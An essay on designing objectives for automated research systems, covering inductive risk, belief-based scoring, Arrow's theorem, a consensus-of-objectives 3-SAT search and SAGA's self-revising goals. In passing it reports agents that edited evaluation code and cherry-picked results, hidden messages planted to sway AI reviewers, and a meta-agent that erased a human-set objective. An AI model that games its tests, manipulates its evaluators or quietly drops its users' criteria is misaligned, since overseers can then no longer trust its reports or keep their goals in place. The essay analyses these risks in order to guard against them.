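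The correction supports the claim that A-Lab usually made what it was aiming for, under that broad definition of success, but it doesn't support the claim about novelty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 of the compounds and found that 22 have disordered relatives that chemists had already reported. New materials are still possible, but they may be rarer than the first headline suggested. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes attempts to make 34 compounds from databases of predictions. Three had the predicted ordered structure and were new to the literature. The experiments used one quick method of synthesis, so other methods might have produced more.

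Corrections don't reach everyone who saw the original claim. The copy of the amended paper in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a summary line that credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. A research system that reads thousands of summaries could easily repeat the old claim with an accurate citation.

### How much evidence a claim needs

Some chemists may waste a few weeks if A-Lab wrongly reports a success, but patients may die if the hospital system wrongly reports that drug A is safe. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists must take such differences into account. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he said we should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of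 belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

In a simple case, the threshold can be calculated. Let C be the cost of withdrawing a safe drug and H the cost of keeping a harmful one. Doctors should withdraw drug A if the probability that it is harmful exceeds

C / (C + H)

If drug A is one of many similar painkillers, C might be 1 and H might be 9, so the threshold is 10%. If it is the only treatment for a fatal illness, the values might be reversed, and the threshold is 90%. A 40% probability of harm would justify withdrawing the drug in the first case and keeping it in the second. A system that reports only that "drug A is harmful" has chosen a threshold for the doctors, who may not realise it.

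Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply in 1956. Scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people apply their own thresholds. Reporting probabilities suits automated systems well, since a program can attach one to every claim, however many there are, and different hospitals can use the same number in different ways.

Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40% has accepted the claim that the probability is 40%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Heather Douglas has since made a more practical objection, that scientists make risky choices long before they calculate a probability. One of her examples is a study of the pollutant dioxin, in which experts examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting every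 borderline slide as a tumour leads to more false alarms, and counting none leads to more missed dangers.

The hospital system faces the same choice. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients on drug A have clear kidney damage and 20 have borderline test results. The rate of damage is 3% or 5%, depending on how the system counts the borderline cases, and every later probability depends on that decision. The system can reduce the problem by reporting both figures, but it can't do this for every choice, because twenty choices with two options each give more than a million combinations. It also needs some threshold for what is worth mentioning to decide which ten findings the doctor should read.

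Jeffrey's reply is therefore good but incomplete advice. The hospital should ask for probabilities and also ask which choices would change them most.

### Scoring what readers believe

A better reporting objective would reward a system for leaving its readers with accurate beliefs. The hospital could have doctors read a report, ask them how likely each finding is to hold up, and then test the findings in a second group of patients. The Brier score would measure how far the doctors' estimates were from the results.

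Suppose a system runs 500 tests and gets ten findings, three of which will hold up. One report presents the ten findings without mentioning the other 490 tests, and the doctors give each finding an 80% chance of holding up. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.46. A second report presents the same findings but explains that they came from 500 tests and that chance alone would produce about 25 apparent findings. The doctors lower their estimate to 30%, and their score falls to 0.21, so the system would get more credit for the second report. A checker who only marked sentences true or false would rate the two reports equally.

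The second part of the objective would be to disclose everything the system tried. The system should have a log that lists every hypothesis, dataset, measure and failed run, and records when the system chose each one. The software that runs the language model should write this log automatically, because a model that writes its own log can leave things out. Auditors could then compare the report with the log, or rerun the system to see how much its choices depended on the results.

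Developers would have to expect a system to exploit both parts. If it knew which questions the doctors would answer, it could explain those well and mislead the doctors about the rest. The hospital could prevent this by drawing questions at random from the full log after the system had finished writing. A system could also disclose everything in a file too long for anyone to read. The doctors should therefore spend only as much time on a report as they normally would before answering.

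Using language models as readers would be cheaper, but it would give the system something new to exploit. Luo and colleagues note that people have already hidden messages in papers to win over AI reviewers, and that this often works. The second group of patients is also essential, because without it the hospital would have to score beliefs against someone's opinion of the truth, and the system could raise its score by persuading that person.

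Some searching may never appear in a log. A model might draw on similar data from its training, or choose an analysis after glancing at a chart. Rerunning the system on different data can reveal some of this, because its choices will change with the data. Testing the findings on new patients would also help, since a pattern found by searching one set of patients will usually disappear in another.

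A system can even mislead readers by disclosing too many tests. One popular correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the p-value in place k with k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With 500 tests of false hypotheses, a finding in first place needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. If the system adds 100 tests with obvious answers, such as whether heavier patients have larger waists, those will take the first 100 places. The next finding needs a p-value of only 101 × 0.05/600, or about 0.0084, and roughly four of the 500 false hypotheses would have p-values that low by chance. The hospital could prevent this by applying the correction only to tests whose answers its doctors didn't already know.

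## Combining several goals and revising them

The hospital wants more from its system than honest reports. It would also like findings that explain something, change what doctors believe and help patients, and few projects do all of these well. Suppose the system proposes three further studies of drug A, and the doctors score each one out of 10:

| Project | Depth | Surprise | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
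| A: how the drug damages kidneys | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| B: why one older age group escapes the damage | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| C: whether some wards give too high a dose | 1 | 4 | 9 |

No project beats another on every criterion, so the hospital needs a rule for combining the scores. Most rules depend on an assumption about how much of one good makes up for the loss of another.

### Four ways to combine criteria

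A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, B wins with 17 points, ahead of A with 16 and C with 14. A wins if depth counts double, and C wins if benefit does. Equal weights mean that one extra point for depth makes up for one point less of benefit to patients, whether the project has a lot of benefit or hardly any. Few doctors could defend that trade-off. It also depends on the scale, since scoring depth out of 100 instead of 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

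Minimum thresholds need no exchange rate between criteria. If the hospital rejects any project that scores below 3 on any criterion, only B is left. But raising the minimum for benefit to 4 would reject B too, and lowering every minimum to 1 would let all three through. Thresholds work best for requirements that nothing should outweigh, such as prohibitions on dangerous research. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) describes how Heather Douglas separates a theory's minimum requirements, internal consistency and agreement with the evidence, from qualities that are merely desirable. It also warns that scientists who always pursued the best-established theory would miss the point of pursuit, so thresholds for new ideas shouldn't be too high.

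Strict priority ranks projects by the most important criterion and uses the others only to break ties. Putting depth first selects A, putting surprise first selects B, and putting benefit first selects C. Under this rule, the smallest gain on the top criterion outweighs any gain on the others. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects to choosing scientific theories this way with fit to the data as the top criterion, because data contain noise and a theory that fits them slightly better may only be fitting the noise. The same objection applies here because the doctors' scores are also noisy.

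Voting treats each criterion as a voter and uses only its ranking of the projects. The ranking is A, B, C by depth, B, C, A by surprise, and C, A, B by benefit. A beats B on depth and benefit, B beats C on depth and surprise, and C beats A on surprise and benefit, so no project beats both of the others. The system's choice of study for patients then depends on which pair it compares first. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it selects C. If it starts with B and C, it selects A.

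### How often votes go in a circle

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for such circles in a standard test of language models that covers 57 subjects. They treated measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters, and found at least one circle in 51 of the subjects. Even so, majority voting gave a consistent order in about 94% of the nearly 200,000 cases they checked.

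Whether majority voting produces circular rankings depends on how different the criteria are. With three measures of accuracy, voting was consistent in almost every case, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in only 81% of cases. Depth, surprise and benefit are more like the second set because they measure different things.

With three projects and three criteria, there can't be a circle if at least one project never comes last. In the doctors' table, each project comes last once. If the order by benefit were C, B, A instead, B would never come last and would beat both others. When there is a circle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend finding the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, then choosing within the group by what the user cares about most. Finding this group could reduce 500 projects to three, but it wouldn't help the hospital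 choose among A, B and C.

The system could instead use a Borda count, giving two points for each first place and one for each second place. A, B and C then tie with three points each. Suppose the system adds project D, a slightly worse version of A that ranks just behind A on every criterion. With four projects, a first place is worth three points, a second place two and a third place one, so the totals are 6 for A, 5 for C, 4 for B and 3 for D. Adding D has broken the tie in A's favor. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. This is a serious weakness for a system that writes its own hypotheses, since it can produce dozens of near-copies.

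### Arrow's theorem and theory choice

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Applied to the hospital's criteria, Arrow's four conditions are:

- The rule gives a consistent order whatever the rankings are.
- If one project is better than another on every criterion, the rule puts it higher.
- No single criterion always decides.
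- The order of two projects depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

With three or more projects, no rule that uses only rankings meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, strict priority fails the third, and the Borda count fails the fourth.

Okasha applied this result to theoretical virtues such as accuracy and simplicity. Kuhn had argued that scientists can reasonably weigh these virtues in many ways. Okasha pointed out that if theories can only be ranked on each virtue, there is no acceptable way to combine the rankings, which is a worse problem than Kuhn's.

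Okasha borrows a solution that the economist Amartya Sen found for social choices. Rankings leave out how far apart the options are, and a rule that also uses this information can meet all four conditions if people can compare the criteria to some extent. For example, Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability the theory gives to the evidence. A theory with values of 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.10 and beats one with 0.6 and 0.1, which scores 0.06.

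Multiplying the doctors' scores gives 144 for B, 90 for A and 36 for C. Scoring depth out of 100 would make each product ten times larger without changing the order, so the criteria don't need a common unit. They do need a true zero, and the hospital would have to accept that doubling one score makes up for halving another. But many other rules also meet the conditions, so avoiding Arrow's problem of having no acceptable rule leaves Kuhn's problem of choosing among many.

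Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubts that scientists often have the extra information. They can measure the simplicity of a statistical model by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s had nothing to count when they debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that the escape works only in some cases.

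Michael Morreau objects that Arrow's first condition is too demanding. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, no new evidence could change that, so a rule needn't handle the opposite ranking. Okasha accepts this point but replies that impossibility results also hold for many restricted sets of rankings, and that nobody has shown in general that theory choice avoids them. Morreau's objection also doesn't help the hospital much, because evidence can change how surprising or beneficial a project looks.

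The most practical reply is to ask for grades. In *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) has scientists grade every theory on every criterion using one scale, such as "very good", "good", "fair" and "poor". Infinitely many rules for combining these grades meet conditions similar to Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem recommends Majority Judgment, which gives each option its median grade. Suppose project B gets "very good" for surprise, "good" for depth and "poor" for benefit, so its median is "good". A and C each get one "very good", one "fair" and one "poor", so their median is "fair" and B wins.

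A median limits the effect of one mistaken grade, but it ignores which criterion received which grade. B would still win even if it had no benefit to patients. On this scale, "good" for depth also counts as much as "good" for benefit, so the graders are already comparing depth with benefit when they choose a grade.

Arrow's theorem is therefore not much of an obstacle for a research system, because doctors can supply scores or grades. Choosing the weights is harder. The hospital can sometimes avoid choosing them, because a funder can divide the money between rival projects instead of ranking them, as Boyer-Kassem notes. If all three studies only analyse existing data, the system might as well run them all.

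### Consensus among 42 objectives

Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, tried combining rankings in a system that also writes its own objectives. The task was to design programs, called solvers, for 3-SAT problems. Each problem lists conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the solver has to make each variable true or false so that every condition is met. Testing a solver on small problems is quick, but one that solves them fast may perform very poorly on large ones, so the system needs a proxy for performance at large sizes.

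The language model GPT-5.2 played four roles. A planner suggested directions, a designer wrote solvers, and an objective agent wrote short programs that turned test results into scores. A meta-agent reviewed the objectives. The search produced 414 solvers and used 42 objectives, which the system combined like this:

1. It scored every solver with every objective.
2. It turned the scores into ranks, so that an objective with large numbers couldn't dominate.
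3. It compared every two objectives using Kendall's τ, which is the share of solver pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.
4. It gave each objective a weight proportional to max(median τ, 0) × 0.9ᵃ, where a is the objective's age in rounds.
5. It averaged each solver's ranks using these weights and put the solver with the lowest average first.

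An objective with a median τ of 0.8 that is ten rounds old gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, less than a new one with a median of 0.5. An objective that mostly disagrees with the others gets a weight of zero. The meta-agent could then raise or lower any weight.

On new problems with 2,560 variables, the solver that the consensus ranked first needed about 655,000 steps, while a carefully tuned older solver hadn't solved half of them after 25 million. The improvement didn't carry over to every kind of problem. On one harder family with 640 variables, the new solver needed about 124,000 steps and the older one 71,000.

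Zhang and colleagues also ran searches with other objectives to see how much the consensus had contributed. For each search, they measured the largest problem size at which its solvers solved more than half of the test problems within a set budget. Every search started from a solver that reached size 453.

| Objective guiding the search | Largest size reached |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the meta-agent | 905 |
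| One fixed expert objective, first run | 2,560 |
| One fixed expert objective, second run | 640 |
| One fixed objective written by a language model | 905 |
| Share of size-320 problems solved | 453 |

The searches in the last two rows were shorter, with 62 new designs instead of 166. The expert objective produced both the best and the worst of the four longer runs, and its better run produced the fastest solver on the largest problems. The test sizes were 640, 905, 1,280, 1,810 and 2,560, and the consensus run landed halfway between the two expert runs when counted in steps between these sizes.

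This is weak evidence that consensus finds better solvers on average. Zhang and colleagues mainly argue that consensus gives a more stable ranking with fewer blind spots. That is plausible, but one new consensus run isn't enough to tell how much its results vary. The original search reached 1,810, but it merged several earlier searches, so the comparison isn't fair. The consensus also had the expert objective to build on.

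### When the objectives share an error

Zhang and colleagues admit that agreement can't distinguish a well-informed majority from an echo chamber. In their archive, a group of 23 closely related objectives held 74% of the weight. The meta-agent was supposed to guard against this, but after its adjustments the group held 90%. The same language model wrote nearly all the objectives and reviewed them, so its mistakes could easily have appeared at both stages.

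The hospital could have the same trouble if its system wrote 20 objectives based on citations and one based on benefit to patients. The citation objectives would agree with one another and share most of the weight. If heavily cited projects tended to help patients less, the benefit objective would get a weight of zero because it disagreed with the others, even though the doctors cared about it most.

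The method can't settle the choice among A, B and C either. Any two of the three criteria agree on one pair of projects and disagree on two, so every τ is −1/3 and every weight is zero. The software then gives all the objectives equal weight, and the three projects tie. Consensus suits imperfect measures of one goal, such as solving large problems. When the goals conflict, disagreement isn't a sign of error, and a method that penalises it may remove the criterion that covers what the others miss.

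### SAGA

*Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that rewrites its objectives between rounds of search. A user states a goal in ordinary language. A planner proposes measurable objectives, and an implementer writes code to score candidates against them. An optimizer then searches for high-scoring candidates while the objectives stay fixed. An analyzer examines the best candidates and reports what is wrong with them, and the planner revises the objectives for the next round.

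For example, the antibiotic search started with objectives such as high predicted activity against *E. coli* and low toxicity. The analyzer detected that the molecules with the highest predicted activity tended to look less like usable drugs, and that many contained chemical groups the body breaks down quickly. The planner added objectives for stability in the body and similarity to drugs, and the next candidates were better balanced.

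The laboratory results are promising but modest. Du and colleagues made 28 of the molecules. When combined with a substance that helps drugs get into the bacteria, four stopped more than 80% of bacterial growth at the test dose. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at its effective dose. In another task, SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Of the 24 nanobodies the team tested, three attached to it.

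SAGA's combined score separated those three from the other 21 better than chance would explain (p = 0.03), while none of the individual measures did so at the 5% level. But three successes is a very small sample. The laboratory tests also included only SAGA's designs, so they don't show whether a search with fixed objectives would have done worse. The evidence for revising objectives comes mostly from computer scores, by which the optimizer alone produced less balanced candidates.

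Users can choose how much to be involved. In co-pilot mode, scientists approve or edit both the analysis and the new objectives. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the analysis, and in autopilot mode they review neither. Autopilot did about as well as the other modes at designing very hard materials. For chemical plant designs, however, the results varied more when people were less involved, which Du and colleagues attribute to the designs' sensitivity to the weights.

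### Goodhart's law in practice

Both projects provide good examples of measures that stopped working once a search began to maximise them:

| Proxy | What the search favoured | What the proxy left out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity against *E. coli* | Molecules unlike usable drugs | Stability in the body and other practical needs |
| Purity of the separated liquids | A chemical plant with equipment that did nothing useful | Cost |
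| Magnetic strength and low supply risk | Magnets that would probably be unstable | Stability, and magnetism at high temperatures |
| Predicted speed on problems with 2,000 variables | A solver tested only on problems with up to 320 | Evidence from large problems |

The last case is the expert objective from the 3-SAT experiment. It extrapolated from small problems and ranked solver 247 second of 414 because that solver's results fell almost perfectly on a smooth curve. Solver 340 ranked sixth, although it had already solved problems with 1,810 variables. The consensus put solver 247 in 172nd place because other objectives rewarded success on large problems.

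Each of these proxies was reasonable. A plant that separates liquids badly is useless, so purity is a sensible goal, but maximising purity alone does not penalise unnecessary equipment.

A proxy can also fail when several candidates reach its maximum score. The share of size-320 problems solved is a reasonable measure until several solvers can solve them all. Those solvers then get the same score, and the search guided by this measure never improved on its starting point.

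SAGA usually revises its goals by adding what was missing or limiting what was excessive. In the magnet search, it set a threshold for supply risk, so that lowering the risk further did not improve a candidate's score. This works only for faults that the analyzer detects. A language model trained on a lot of chemistry text will recognise a fragile molecule, but it could easily miss a fault that no chemist has described.

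### Does revision solve the problem or move it up a level?

A system that revises its objectives needs a standard for deciding whether a new objective is better than the old one. Zhang and colleagues say that optimising a higher-level objective "pushes the same specification and gaming problem up one level". They use many objectives to avoid relying on one, but their meta-agent still judges those objectives against a written goal, which it could misread.

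Revising the objectives worked in the 3-SAT experiment because the objective agent couldn't change the tests. It could change how it scored results, but a solver still had to solve a large problem within its budget to pass. In earlier trials with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw goals drift, and agents edited the evaluation code and picked out favourable results. Laboratory tests play a similar role for SAGA, because changing an objective doesn't affect whether a nanobody attaches to PD-L1.

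So revision can largely solve the problem when a proxy poorly predicts something that people can eventually measure. Suppose the hospital's system estimates which patients will have kidney damage. If its estimates are bad, next year's blood tests will show it, and the system can replace the formula. This takes time and money, and a search can still exploit whatever the blood tests miss, but the errors don't have to continue indefinitely.

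Measurements can't show whether depth should count twice as much as benefit. If the system changes that weight, the old and new choices will each score better under the weight that produced them, so the scores can't show which weight is better. Someone or something else has to decide that. Another program could judge the weights, but it would need weights of its own, so people have to set them at some point.

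People will still need to revise the weights, since they often discover what they value during research. Like SAGA's analyzer, the system can help by reporting that the current objective seems to leave something out, and the doctors can then decide whether it matters.

### Which revisions need human approval

Requiring approval for every change would waste most of the benefit of automation. Without approval, the system could fix a bug in its scoring code or switch to a more accurate way of predicting kidney damage, as long as it keeps a record and the new method does better on patients whose data weren't used to develop it. These changes only improve how the system measures something people have already chosen.

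Someone at the hospital should approve a revision that does any of the following:

- changes the weight of one good against another, such as depth against benefit
- drops or replaces a criterion that people set
- lowers a threshold for safety or strength of evidence
- changes the tests, the data or the definition of success

Revisions to a system's own tests are the most important to control, because a system that can change its tests can make any other revision look like an improvement.

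A revision can look like a technical improvement and yet change what the user asked for. In the magnet search, the user had asked for a low score on an index of supply risk. In semi-pilot mode, SAGA introduced a different index that directly penalises rare-earth elements. Du and colleagues suggest that it may be better than the original, but a company with a secure source of rare earths might disagree.

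Old objectives can also disappear gradually. In the consensus method, an objective loses about half its weight every six or seven rounds, whoever wrote it. The meta-agent's last recorded adjustments reduced the weight of the original, human-written objective to zero. They came too late to affect any solver, but a search using that objective alone had found the fastest one. The hospital could prevent this by exempting its doctors' criteria from automatic weight loss.

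If the system proposed twenty revisions a day, the doctors would soon approve them without reading them. The system should group the proposals and show which projects would enter or leave the top ten under each one. A busy doctor can judge "study the doses on the wards before the drug's mechanism" much more easily than "raise the weight of benefit from 1 to 2". In the 3-SAT archive, the meta-agent's adjustments left nine of the top ten solvers in place, so a reviewer could have checked their effect quickly. A small effect on today's list doesn't justify lowering a safety threshold, though, because a project that the old threshold would have stopped may not appear until next month.
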